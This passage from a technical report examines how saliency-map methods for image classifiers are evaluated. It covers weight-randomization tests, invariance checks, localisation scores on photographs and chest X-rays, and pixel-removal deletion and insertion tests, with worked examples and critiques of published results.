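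Even pixels that reach the upper layers tend to keep their relative importance. Suppose one group of neurons just below the random layers is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size. If the random weights give the stronger group a positive total effect on a neuron above, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of having an equal or larger effect. So regions that strongly excite the lower layers will usually dominate the map, whatever the random weights are.

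Some networks also contain skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. When the team randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed clearly correlated with the original ones, because much of the signal had bypassed the random layer. The LRP map hardly changed either, which is the right result when the scores are still similar.

This may help explain a conflict that prompted the work. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly on the weight test, but they were clearly better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients at finding patches that lowered the predicted probability when blurred. Binder and colleagues accept that blurring also has problems, so the conflict doesn't prove that the weight test is wrong.

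### What a pass and a fail allow an author to claim

The objections weaken rankings of methods more than they weaken findings of clear failure. The argument about intact lower layers doesn't apply when the whole network is random, and Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed even then. An author can conclude from such a failure that the method can't help debug that kind of network on that kind of image, since the map would have looked almost the same if the network had learned nothing. The result from the paired photographs is a reason not to extend this conclusion to every task.

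If a map barely changes when only some layers are randomised, the failure is harder to interpret. The author should first check how much the network's output changed. If the class scores are still close to the original ones, a similar map may be the correct answer. If the scores have become meaningless and the map still ranks the pixels in exactly the same order, it must not depend on the randomised layers.

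Passing the randomization test shows only that the map depends on the model's weights in some way. It doesn't show that the highlighted pixels mattered, and a method whose similarity to the original map falls to 0.1 isn't necessarily better than one that stops at 0.3. Binder and colleagues recommend using the score only to decide whether randomization had an effect, which is consistent with the original idea of the test as a basic check.

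They also suggest comparing the maps only on pixels that the lower layers respond to, or removing the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. Either change would make the comparison fairer, but they admit that these changes are hard to define formally or have to be tailored to each network design. Yona and Greenfeld instead design a task for which the map ought to change. Their approach is easier for most authors to copy, although it provides less evidence about the task people will use the method for.

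### Two reports from 2026

*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) shows why one similarity measure is not enough. It introduces a small classifier for medical images that divides each image into 196 patches and scores each patch as part of making its prediction. These scores form a built-in saliency map. Angelakis compared this map and several others before and after randomising all the weights, using 28 images from seven datasets.

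| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

Only about 11% of the patches in the built-in map's top tenth stayed there, close to the roughly 10% expected by chance. Yet the cosine similarity between the two maps was 0.963, which suggests that the map hardly changed. Cosine similarity treats each map as a long list of numbers and measures whether the two lists point in the same direction.

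Both figures can be right because the scores are all positive and fairly even. Take the maps (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0). Their cosine similarity is 0.99, since all the numbers are close to 1, but their rank correlation is −0.5. To see which patches matter most, the ranks and the overlap are more relevant than the cosine. Angelakis concludes this too and warns against relying on the cosine alone.

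The paper also states that Integrated Gradients was the most sensitive method on all four measures, the fourth being divergence between maps. Its figures support this only for the cosine and the divergence. By rank correlation and overlap, Integrated Gradients kept more of its original map than the built-in method did. Given the 28 images and the problems of ranking methods by this test, it would have been safer to report only that every method's patch order changed greatly.

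Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, report that one of their own saliency methods failed the weight test. They rewrite a trained ReLU network as the difference between two networks without negative weights, and derive three methods from it: SplitCAM, SplitGrad and SplitLRP. When they randomised the last three layers of VGG16, SplitLRP's rank correlation stayed at 1.00 to two decimal places in all four versions they tested, and the correlation of its edge directions was above 0.99.

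This partial failure is unambiguous. Some of the map should have survived because the convolutional layers were intact, but the last three layers turn convolutional features into class scores. A map that doesn't respond to changes in those three layers can hardly explain why the network chose one class over another. Zimmermann and Loho suggest that the non-negative weights make the gradients in the rewritten network so large that changes in the final layers hardly affect the result.

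Reporting only SSIM would have hidden the fact that SplitLRP ignored the random layers. Its SSIM was between 0.45 and 0.56, lower than the 0.58 for Integrated Gradients, so it appeared to be the more sensitive of the two. Yet Integrated Gradients did respond to the random layers, and its rank correlation was only 0.10.

They are less careful about their better results. They write that SplitCAM and SplitGrad changed substantially more than all the existing methods they tested, particularly by rank correlation and SSIM, but their figures support this only for SSIM. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had lower rank correlations than most versions of the two new methods, and much lower correlations of edge directions.

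### Changes that should leave the map alone

A map should change when the model changes, and it should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. A map of newly drawn random numbers does well on the weight test but would fail this second requirement, because two maps of the same image and network would differ.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues tested one such irrelevant change in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017). They added a constant to the input data, a common step in preparing images, without affecting the model, and found that numerous methods gave incorrect scores as a result. They propose a requirement called input invariance, which means that a saliency method must respond to a transformation of the input only as the model does.

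Gradient times input can change just because the software stores an image differently. Suppose a network takes one pixel, x, and outputs 3x, so a pixel value of 1 gives 3. If the software instead stores each pixel value 2 units higher, as u = x + 2, a network that outputs 3u − 6 gives the same result for every image. The pixel is now stored as 3, and the output is still 3. The gradient is 3 in both networks, but gradient times input rises from 3 to 9.

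The Integrated Gradients score also rises from 3 to 9 if the reference value remains 0, but it stays at 3 if the reference moves to 2 along with the image. So the problem comes less from the formula than from treating 0 as "nothing there" regardless of what it represents in the data. Researchers can avoid this by deciding what the reference value should mean, such as black, and checking that the software uses the number for it.

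Tiny changes to an image are a harder case. Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou as an attack that manipulates saliency maps, and Angelakis cites it as evidence that explanations can be fragile under visually negligible changes to the image. A reader would expect similar maps for two images that look the same to a person and get the same prediction.

A correct map can change sharply when the input barely changes, even if the model and its output stay the same. Suppose the output is the larger of two inputs, a and b. When a is 1.01 and b is 1, the output is 1.01 and the gradient assigns all the importance to a. If the values are swapped, the output is the same but the gradient assigns all the importance to b. The gradient is correct both times, because a tiny increase in the smaller input would not change the output. The instability comes from the function, so a method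 that smoothed it away would report the gradient less accurately.

It would still be misleading to tell a user that the prediction depended on a and not b. How much fragility counts against a method therefore depends on what its author claims. It is a serious problem if the map is meant to show the reason for a prediction, but much less of one if the map is meant to show the effect of very small changes to that exact image. An unchanged label is also weak evidence that the model's behaviour has stayed the same, so the experimenter should check whether the model's response to the highlighted pixels changed too.

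Stability is also easy to achieve by ignoring the model. Zimmermann and Loho measured how much each map changed under small disturbances of the image. SplitLRP, which had barely reacted to random weights, was the most stable method in their main comparison on VGG16. Angelakis added slight noise to the images and found that a control map of random scores had a cosine similarity of 1.000 with itself, presumably because the software produced the same random scores again. The two requirements catch different kinds of empty map:

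| Control map | Changes when the weights are random | Stays the same after a tiny change to the image |
|---|---|---|
| New random numbers each time | Yes | No |
| The same random numbers each time | No | Yes |
| Edge drawing | No | Almost entirely |

Reporting both tests rules out all three, but someone could still design a useless method that passes both. A program could use the network's weights to choose a random pattern and display it for every image. The pattern would change completely when the weights changed and stay the same after a tiny change to the image, but it would contain no information about which pixels mattered.

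## Does the map fall on the right part of the image?

A localisation score measures how much of a map falls inside a box or outline that a person drew around the object, so it would reveal a map that stays the same for every photograph. Large collections of photographs already come with such boxes, so an author needs little more than computing time to run the test.

### Four scores on one grid

Suppose an image has 16 cells, and the object fills the four cells in bold. The numbers are one map's scores.

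| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | **6** | **3** | 1 |
| 0 | **2** | **1** | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In the formulas below, Mᵢ is the score of cell i and B is the set of cells inside the box.

The pointing game, which Zhang and colleagues introduced alongside Excitation Backprop, uses only the cell with the highest score. If that cell is in B, the map counts as a hit, and otherwise as a miss. Accuracy over many images is hits / (hits + misses). The highest score here is 6, which is in B, so this map is a hit. If the 5 in the corner were a 7, the map would be a miss, even with every other score unchanged.

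The energy inside the box is the share of the map's total score that falls in B:

Σ_{i in B} Mᵢ / Σᵢ Mᵢ = 12/20 = 0.6

On this image, a map that gives every cell the same score gets 4/16 = 0.25, because the box covers 4 of the 16 cells.

Intersection over union (IoU) first turns the map into a region T, which contains every cell whose score reaches some threshold. It then divides the number of cells that T and B share by the number that belong to either:

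IoU = |T ∩ B| / |T ∪ B|

At a threshold of half the maximum, T contains the cells scoring 6, 5 and 3, and the IoU is 2/5 = 0.4. At a third of the maximum, the IoU is 3/5 = 0.6. At 15% of the maximum, T contains all eight cells above zero, and the IoU is 4/8 = 0.5.

Weakly supervised localisation uses the map to draw a box around the object. It is called weakly supervised because the network was trained with class labels but no boxes. Selvaraju and colleagues keep everything above 15% of the map's maximum, find the largest connected segment and draw a box around it. In the grid, that segment is the object plus the 1 to its right, so the box covers six cells and has an IoU of 4/6 = 0.67. The ImageNet localisation challenge accepts a box if its IoU is above 0.5 and the network also predicts the right class.

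The 5 in the corner is the second-highest value in the map. It lowers the energy score from 0.8 to 0.6 but does not affect the pointing game or the final box. An author who reports only one of these scores should explain why it suits the claim.

### What else goes into the score

A localisation score depends on the classifier and the processing steps as well as the saliency method. Selvaraju and colleagues used saliency maps to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet images, based on each network's top predicted class. Grad-CAM was wrong on 56.51% of images, compared with 57.20% for Class Activation Mapping (CAM), the older method that Grad-CAM generalises, and 61.12% for the gradient.

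In these figures, an image counts as wrong whenever the network names the wrong class, however good the box is. CAM requires a particular kind of final layer, so it used a modified and retrained network, which misclassified 33.40% of the images. Grad-CAM used the original network, which misclassified 30.38%. Grad-CAM therefore drew an acceptable box for 62% of the images its network classified correctly (43.49/69.62), and CAM for 64% (42.80/66.60). CAM was slightly better at drawing boxes, but its classifier was slightly worse.

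When the networks were allowed five guesses, CAM also had a lower total error than Grad-CAM (45.14% against 46.41%), so the team's conclusion that Grad-CAM outperformed all existing approaches at this task is too broad. Grad-CAM's clearer advantage is that it doesn't require changing or retraining the network.

GrabCut, a program that separates foreground from background, processed the gradients before they were scored. It probably accounts for some of the gradient's 61.12%.

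The usual pointing game is also limited because it gives the saliency method the class to look for and tests only classes that are present in the image. Selvaraju's team changed the rules to include absent classes. They made a map for each of the network's five most likely classes and rejected a class if its map's highest score was below a threshold. Rejecting an absent class counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% under these rules, and a contrastive version of Excitation Backprop scored 60.30%.

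This test is more demanding, because a method that draws nearly the same map for every class can't do well at both pointing and rejecting. But it needs a different control, a blank map that rejects every class. If two of the five classes are in the photograph, a blank map scores 60%, so the 70.58% would be easier to interpret beside the blank map's score on the same images.

### Pointing at the centre

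Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle of the picture. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, included a control that always points at the centre of the image, without using the network. The table gives their pointing-game results for VGG16 on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 20 object classes. In the difficult images, the object covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one object of another class is present.

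| Method | All images | Above the centre | Difficult images | Above the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 69.6 | – | 42.4 | – |
| Deconvolution | 67.5 | −2.1 | 44.2 | 1.8 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 75.9 | 6.3 | 53.0 | 10.6 |
| Gradient | 76.3 | 6.7 | 56.9 | 14.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 17.0 | 74.0 | 31.6 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 17.3 | 75.1 | 32.7 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 18.4 | 76.1 | 33.7 |

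Deconvolution is an earlier method related to Guided Backpropagation. Extremal perturbations, the team's own method, searches for the region of a given size that keeps the class score highest when everything else is blurred.

Readers need the first row to judge the other scores. Deconvolution found two objects out of three, but pointing at the centre does better, with a score of 69.6. The gradient's 76.3 is only 6.7 points higher than that.

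The control also makes datasets easier to compare. On COCO, which has busier scenes, Grad-CAM scored only 54.2 with the same type of network. But the centre control scored 27.8, so Grad-CAM's margin of 26.4 was larger than on PASCAL VOC.

The methods' scores differ more on difficult images, where Grad-CAM's lead over the gradient grows from 10.3 points to 17.1, and the gradient's lead over Guided Backpropagation grows from 0.4 to 3.9. We would expect this if any map with a bright spot near the middle scored well on many of the easy images.

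Guided Backpropagation's result is the hardest to reconcile with using localisation as evidence of faithfulness. The method beats the centre control on both sets of images, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps for ordinary photographs hardly changed when the network's weights were random. One likely reason is that objects tend to have sharper edges and more detail than their backgrounds, so a map that mainly marks edges will often peak on an object. The centre control can't rule this out, but a control that used an edge drawing, or the same method on a network with random weights, could.

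The ranking of the methods also depends on the network. Guided Backpropagation scored higher than the gradient with ResNet50 (77.2 to 72.3) but lower with VGG16. Extremal perturbations fell behind Grad-CAM with ResNet50, 88.9 to 90.4.

The extremal perturbations method produces masks that are either on or off, so they have no highest point and needed extra processing before they could be scored. Fong and colleagues added together masks of four sizes and blurred the result, and they chose smaller masks for COCO because its objects are smaller. These choices are reasonable, but the score is for the blurred sum, not the sharp masks in the paper's pictures.

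### Ties and blocky maps

In many maps, all the pixels in a block share one score, so hundreds of pixels can tie for the maximum. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) examines how Quantus, a software package for scoring explanations, handles these ties. Quantus counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies inside the object's outline. Suppose the top block has 1,000 pixels, 50 of which overlap the object. The map gets a full hit, although a random pixel from the block would have only a 5% chance of landing on the object. A blank map would score 100%, because all its pixels tie.

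To measure the effect, the paper scored the maps for 565 ImageNet photographs in two further ways. One used the chance that a randomly drawn top pixel falls inside the outline. The other averaged every map over the same 16-by-16-pixel cells, giving a 14-by-14 grid, and then found the maximum. The results below are for a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another.

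| Method | Any top pixel | One random top pixel | Same cells for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.961 | 0.833 | 0.903 |
| LIME | 0.897 | 0.693 | 0.786 |
| LRP-γ | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.968 |
| AttnLRP | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.926 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.835 |
| Gradient | 0.361 | 0.361 | 0.382 |

KernelSHAP and LIME hide and reveal whole patches of the image, about 80 in this experiment, so their maps typically had more than 1,000 pixels tied for the highest score. LRP-γ and AttnLRP, two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, score each pixel separately. KernelSHAP led LRP-γ by almost 9 points under the usual rule but trailed it by 6.5 when all the maps had the same resolution.

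On VGG-16, using the common cells brought most of the methods' scores closer together. LIME fell from 0.972 to 0.899, while Grad-CAM rose from 0.830 to 0.920, slightly ahead of LIME. LRP-γ rose from 0.692 to 0.908. Much of the original difference between these methods therefore came from block size. The plain gradient on the transformer still scored far lower, so block size can't explain its low score.

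Averaging helps fine, noisy maps in which one stray pixel would otherwise decide the result, but it applies the same test to every method. An author whose maps are blocky should at least report how many pixels tie for the highest value.

Block size is less of a problem for the energy score, which the same paper calls attribution localisation. KernelSHAP, which won the pointing game, had only 0.565 of its total score inside the object outlines, compared with 0.644 for LRP-γ. The paper used pixel-by-pixel outlines rather than boxes because a box around a giraffe also contains a lot of sky, and a map that highlights that sky would get full credit for it.

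### High scores and low scores can both mislead

These scores measure plausibility and don't check what the classifier used, so a map loses points for highlighting the letter in the corner of an X-ray even if the classifier relied on it. Evidence outside the outline can also be medically meaningful. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The tube implies that the patient has the condition, but much of it may lie outside the outline of the pneumothorax. A map that correctly shows a classifier relying on the tube will then score badly.

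A high score can also be misleading. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on image search results to tell doctors from nurses. In those images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, which revealed that the network had learned a gender stereotype. Those highlights would fall inside any box drawn around the person, so they would count as hits in the pointing game.

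The same team altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that the network assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner". The Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still marked the right animals. The team presented this as a sign of robustness, and the network may well have kept some evidence for the animals, outweighed by false evidence for an airliner. But even a perfect localisation score on this image would not help a user understand why the network classified it as an airliner.

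An author who tunes a method for localisation can't assume that its maps will also become more faithful. The method proposed in *Playing the Network Backward* has a temperature setting that controls how widely the map spreads over the image. Around the version chosen for the vision transformer, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 raised the share of the map inside the outline from 0.461 to 0.723. But in a pixel-removal test of faithfulness, 0.3 did worst of the eight settings tried, and 0.7 did best. Pixel-removal tests have problems of their own, so this doesn't prove that the sharper maps were less faithful. However, the paper warns that sharper maps can leave out evidence the network used outside the outline.

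A low score can mean that the saliency method failed, that the classifier used the background, or that the outline omits something relevant. You can't tell which from the score alone unless the experimenter arranges the images so that only one region can be responsible for the prediction.

### When finding the object is the claim

The objection doesn't apply if the author claims only that the map locates objects. Outlines are expensive, especially when radiologists have to draw them, and a map from a classifier trained only on labels could be a cheap substitute. For that purpose, a map that highlights the chest tube is wrong even if it is faithful to the classifier.

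*CLARiTy* (2025) makes this kind of claim for a vision transformer that learns from image-level labels and draws boxes around findings on chest X-rays. Its largest gains were on the smallest findings. It scored 0.154 on nodules, where no other method in the comparison exceeded 0.013. The relative improvement is large, but the task remains mostly unsolved. Measuring the improvement requires no assumption about why the classifier made its predictions.

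An author who claims that a map falls on the right part of the image has to compare it with different baselines. The obvious one is a network trained directly on boxes or outlines. Another is a model that gives a location when asked. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) tests this approach by having multimodal language models locate findings in chest X-rays.

The author should also say how many outlines the method needed. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) selected the best layer or attention head for some comparison methods by their average IoU on 144 annotated questions. This makes the comparison fairer. But a method tuned this way depends on annotations, and its score may be lower on new images if the author tuned and tested it on the same ones.

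### Chest X-rays against an average outline

Localisation matters in hospitals because doctors may read a heatmap as showing where disease is. Arun and colleagues chose localisation scores because they found that clinical researchers were using saliency maps to outline abnormalities, though they acknowledge that the maps weren't designed for this.

They tested eight methods on two public collections, one with outlines of pneumothorax (246 positive test images) and one with boxes around signs of pneumonia (601). The team considered every threshold rather than choosing one. Each threshold gives a precision, which is the share of highlighted pixels inside the outline, and a recall, which is the share of the outline that the map highlights. The area under the curve of precision against recall (AUPRC) is 1 for a perfect map. For random scores, it is roughly the share of the image inside the outline.

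Their low control was the average of all the outlines in the training and validation images. It is the same for every patient and contains no information about the classifier. As a high reference, they trained a U-Net to outline pneumothorax and a RetinaNet to draw boxes around pneumonia.

| Map | Pneumothorax, AUPRC | Pneumonia, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline or box | 0.142 | 0.465 |
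| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to localise | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which scores whole regions of the image, beat the average on either task. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and their combination were statistically indistinguishable from the average, and the other four methods were significantly worse. For pneumonia, the average, which is the same picture for every patient, located the disease better than seven of the eight methods.

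The average outline is a harder control to beat than the centre of the image because it reflects the annotators' knowledge of where disease usually appears. A method that scores below the average outline can still reveal something about the classifier, but its score is very weak evidence that it locates disease in a particular patient.

The team also compared each method's localisation with trained and random weights, and the results partly conflict with their randomization test, which used SSIM. XRAI failed that test, and they concluded that its maps don't depend on the trained weights. But XRAI located both conditions significantly better with trained weights than with random ones, so training must have changed the maps in a way that affected localisation. Guided Backpropagation passed the SSIM test, yet training made no significant difference to how well it located pneumonia. SmoothGrad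 located pneumonia better with random weights. Scoring the maps of a random network takes little extra work and shows directly whether localisation depends on what the network learned.

### Chest X-rays against radiologists

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared seven saliency methods with experts on X-rays from Stanford. The X-rays covered nine abnormalities, plus support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others drew separate outlines and marked the most representative point of each finding, which showed how well experts agree.

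Grad-CAM with a DenseNet121 network was generally the best combination, but in the July 2022 version of the preprint, its average IoU across the ten findings was 26.6% below the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% below. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2% by IoU and 65.9% by hit rate. Grad-CAM did worst relative to the radiologists on small findings and those with complex shapes, which is unsurprising because it enlarges a coarse grid.

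Grad-CAM beat the radiologists by IoU on two findings, atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), but it didn't significantly beat them on any finding by hit rate. A plausible reason is that experts can agree on the centre of a hazy patch but not on its border, which lowers their own IoU. The two scores can also differ on a single image. In one example, Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the reference outline, although the IoU was only 0.078.

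The comparison included only images where the network had detected the condition, which favoured the network in one way. Even so, good classification didn't guarantee good localisation. The network was excellent at detecting support devices, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969 (1 is perfect), but Grad-CAM's highest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Saporta and colleagues say it is hard to know whether the model or the saliency method causes results like this.

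*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) repeats the comparison on 520 findings from the same collection. The highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings with a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer. Radiologists scored 88.8%. The gap is still wide, but this is the same saliency method on similar images, so it is weak evidence about newer methods. The transformer's result may also be low because Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional layers.

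The study also reports results from two other hospital collections. With the DenseNet, the hit rate was 48.7% at the American hospital that supplied its internal test data, 54.1% across all the annotated Stanford findings and 32.7% on X-rays from Vietnam. The move to a new hospital doesn't by itself explain the low Vietnamese figure, because Stanford was also new and had a higher hit rate than the original hospital. The collections also differ in which findings they contain and whether these are marked with boxes or outlines.

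One of the best results was a hit rate of 96.4% for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) at the original hospital. The heart is large and in roughly the same place in every chest X-ray, so a control map that always marked that place might do nearly as well. Comparing a map with radiologists measures how far it is from expert performance, but a control map is needed to measure how much of its score comes from anatomy that all patients share.

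Newer comparisons have to handle methods that produce different kinds of map. *AtomEx* (2026) proposes a method that outputs a region with no gradations. To compare it with other methods against radiologists' outlines, the paper reduces every other method's map to a region of the same area in each image, so that no method wins because its threshold happened to be favorable. The paper also reports the area under the ROC curve, which covers all thresholds, and AtomEx came last on it among the methods that worked properly. This score depends on how well a map ranks pixels, and a region with no gradations provides almost no ranking.

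Some researchers still ask clinicians to judge finished heatmaps. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians judged that 95% of 100 maps matched the expected abnormality, but that figure includes partial matches, and all 100 maps came from correctly classified images. The reviewers also saw the heatmap while deciding whether it matched, so they could accept a bright patch in roughly the right area. Radiologists can't make that allowance if they outline the abnormality before seeing the map.

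## Does removing the highlighted pixels change the prediction?

Pixel-removal tests check whether the classifier used the pixels that a map highlights, which a localisation score can't show. They do this by altering those pixels and running the classifier again. The two most popular versions, deletion and insertion, need no human annotations and work with any method that ranks pixels.

### How the tests work

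The idea goes back to pixel flipping, which Bach and colleagues introduced together with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Their pixels had only two possible values, so they could switch a pixel to its other value and see how the classifier's output changed. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended this to colour photographs. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by importance in the map, and filled them with random colours, starting with the most important. After each step they recorded the class score, f. Their measure is the average drop over all the steps:

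1/(L + 1) × Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], where k runs from 0 to L

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the intact photograph, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the photograph after k steps, and L is the number of steps. A good map gives a large value because the score falls early. The team stopped after removing 100 squares, about 16% of the image, and repeated the test with squares removed in random order as a control. LRP, which several of them had helped invent, did best on all three collections of photographs they tried.

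Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the deletion and insertion tests alongside RISE. Deletion starts with the intact image and the probability of the predicted class. The experimenter sets pixels to black from highest-scoring to lowest, a fixed number at a time, and records the probability after each step until the whole image is black. The deletion score is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed.

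Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 as successive quarters of the image are removed. Averaging each pair of neighbouring values gives 0.65, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the mean of these is the area under the curve, 0.29. If the probabilities for another map are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, its area is 0.56. The first map is better by this test because a low area means the important pixels were removed early.

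Insertion instead starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most important first. With a good map, the probability rises quickly, so a larger area under the probability curve is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues started from a blurred image when restoring pixels, because restoring an oval region on a plain background can make the classifier predict a balloon. Blur makes this less likely because it creates fewer sharp edges. For deletion they turned pixels black, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

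On ImageNet with a ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. The comparison doesn't include removing pixels in random order, so readers can't tell how much of a low deletion score comes just from blackening the image. RISE also has an advantage in the deletion test because it builds its map by dimming parts of the image to black, which is almost what the test does.

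### Missing evidence or a strange image?

A classifier trained on ordinary photographs was probably not trained on images with blacked-out patches. If its score drops when the highlighted pixels are blacked out, those pixels may have been important, or the altered image may be too unlike the training images for the score to be informative.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on images altered in this way reached 63.5%. Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 points lost, so most of the drop came from the first network's unfamiliarity with such images, not from missing information.

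This matters more because different maps damage the image in different ways. A speckled map leaves thousands of tiny holes with sharp edges, while a smooth map leaves one large hole. Petsiuk and colleagues themselves avoided masking pixels independently when they designed RISE, because slight changes to pixel values can cause large changes in a model's confidence. A speckled map could therefore get a good deletion score by confusing the classifier, even if it ranks the pixels badly.

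Samek and colleagues found a related problem with images that were unfamiliar to the network even before any pixels were removed. They tested a scene classifier on photographs from the collection it was trained on and from a second collection. Gradient maps initially did clearly better than random order on the first collection, but worse on the second. The researchers' explanation is that the gradient describes only how the output changes near an image, and the network had not learned to give sensible outputs near images from outside its training collection.

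### The replacement value can decide the winner

Even a model that handles every input sensibly can give different results for different replacement values. The table illustrates this with the model f = 3a + b from the start of the report, where a = 1 and b = 4. It lists the model's output before removal, after one input is removed, and after both are removed.

| What happens to a removed input | a first | b first | Better order |
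|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes 0 | 7, 4, 0 | 7, 3, 0 | b first |
| a becomes 0, b becomes 3 | 7, 4, 3 | 7, 6, 3 | a first |
| Falls by 0.5 | 7, 5.5, 5 | 7, 6.5, 5 | a first |
| Rises by 0.5 | 7, 8.5, 9 | 7, 7.5, 9 | b first |

The best map differs between the first two rows, even though the model and its input are the same. If a linear model has weight wᵢ on input xᵢ, replacing that input with rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), so the best deletion order sorts the inputs by this quantity. This quantity is also the Integrated Gradients score when the reference image is r. Integrated Gradients will therefore get a perfect result on any linear model if the test uses the same reference as the method.

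In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove that four methods give the best possible deletion score on a linear model when removed inputs are set to zero: gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE. All four sort the inputs by wᵢxᵢ, the weight times the input value.

Their other result is that the gradient and SmoothGrad are best when removal means adding random noise between 0 and 1. As printed, this is backwards. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to input i adds an average of 0.5wᵢ to the output, and the lowest deletion score comes from disturbing the inputs with the smallest weights first. The last row of the table shows this too. The result holds if the noise is subtracted, as in the row above. The mistake doesn't affect the main conclusion, that the best method depends on the replacement value even for a linear model.

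Picard and colleagues tested how much this matters for real networks by comparing more than 15 saliency methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet50. They tried 11 replacement values, including black, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking by deletion score varied greatly with the replacement value, so an author could choose a value that favours a particular method.

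The ranking by insertion score was much steadier, which is surprising because their results for linear models apply equally to insertion. To look for an explanation, the team measured the distance between the network's internal features for each damaged image and those for the nearest training image. They found that 80% of the insertion score came from strongly out-of-distribution images, while 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal.

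Insertion ranks methods consistently because it starts with an image in which everything has been replaced, which favours methods that quickly restore something the network can recognise. The ranking may therefore be consistent without measuring faithfulness well. Its consistency also depends on the network, since the insertion ranking varied more on a vision transformer.

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, prefer deletion for a similar reason: it starts from the real image and stays close to it at first. They also found that the two tests favour different kinds of map. Dividing the image into a finer grid made their own method's maps sharper and improved their deletion scores, while a coarser grid improved their insertion scores. With a spread-out map, insertion restores useful secondary details along with the main evidence, which helps explain why RISE does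 so well on that test.

Rankings still depend on the replacement value when the insertion and deletion scores are combined. Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score and found that this gave more consistent rankings, but the combined ranking still changed when Picard and colleagues tried a wider range of replacement values.

### An image with nothing in it

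Ideally, a replacement value would remove all the evidence and still leave an image that looks normal to the network. Picard and colleagues found that the existing choices that removed more information also made the image look less normal. Some weren't neutral even on their own, because the network confidently assigned a class to an image containing only the replacement.

Using a generative model to fill the deleted region with realistic content can put the evidence back. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map highlights the snow, the experimenter deletes it, and the generative model fills the gap with more snow. The prediction stays the same, so the faithful map gets a bad score.

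To fix this, the team constructs a replacement image for each network. They search for an image that brings the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, so that the final layer receives almost no evidence for any class. To keep the image reasonably natural, they describe it as a sum of waves, fix the strength of each wave at its average in the dataset, and adjust only the waves' positions. They then use this same image to fill in the removed pixels in every photograph they test.

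This gave a better trade-off than the existing replacement values, but the resulting rankings of methods aren't necessarily more accurate. The team acknowledges that the search may not find the best image. An image that is empty as a whole may stop being empty when parts of it are mixed with a photograph. Because each network needs its own image, scores are also harder to compare between networks.

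An author who doesn't want to construct such an image can choose several replacement values in advance, run deletion with each, and report all the results. If a method scores best with black, average colour and noise, that is much more convincing than if it scores best with only one of them. If which method scores best depends on the replacement value, the author can still make a narrower claim, such as one about the effect of turning the highlighted pixels black.

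### Retraining on the damaged images

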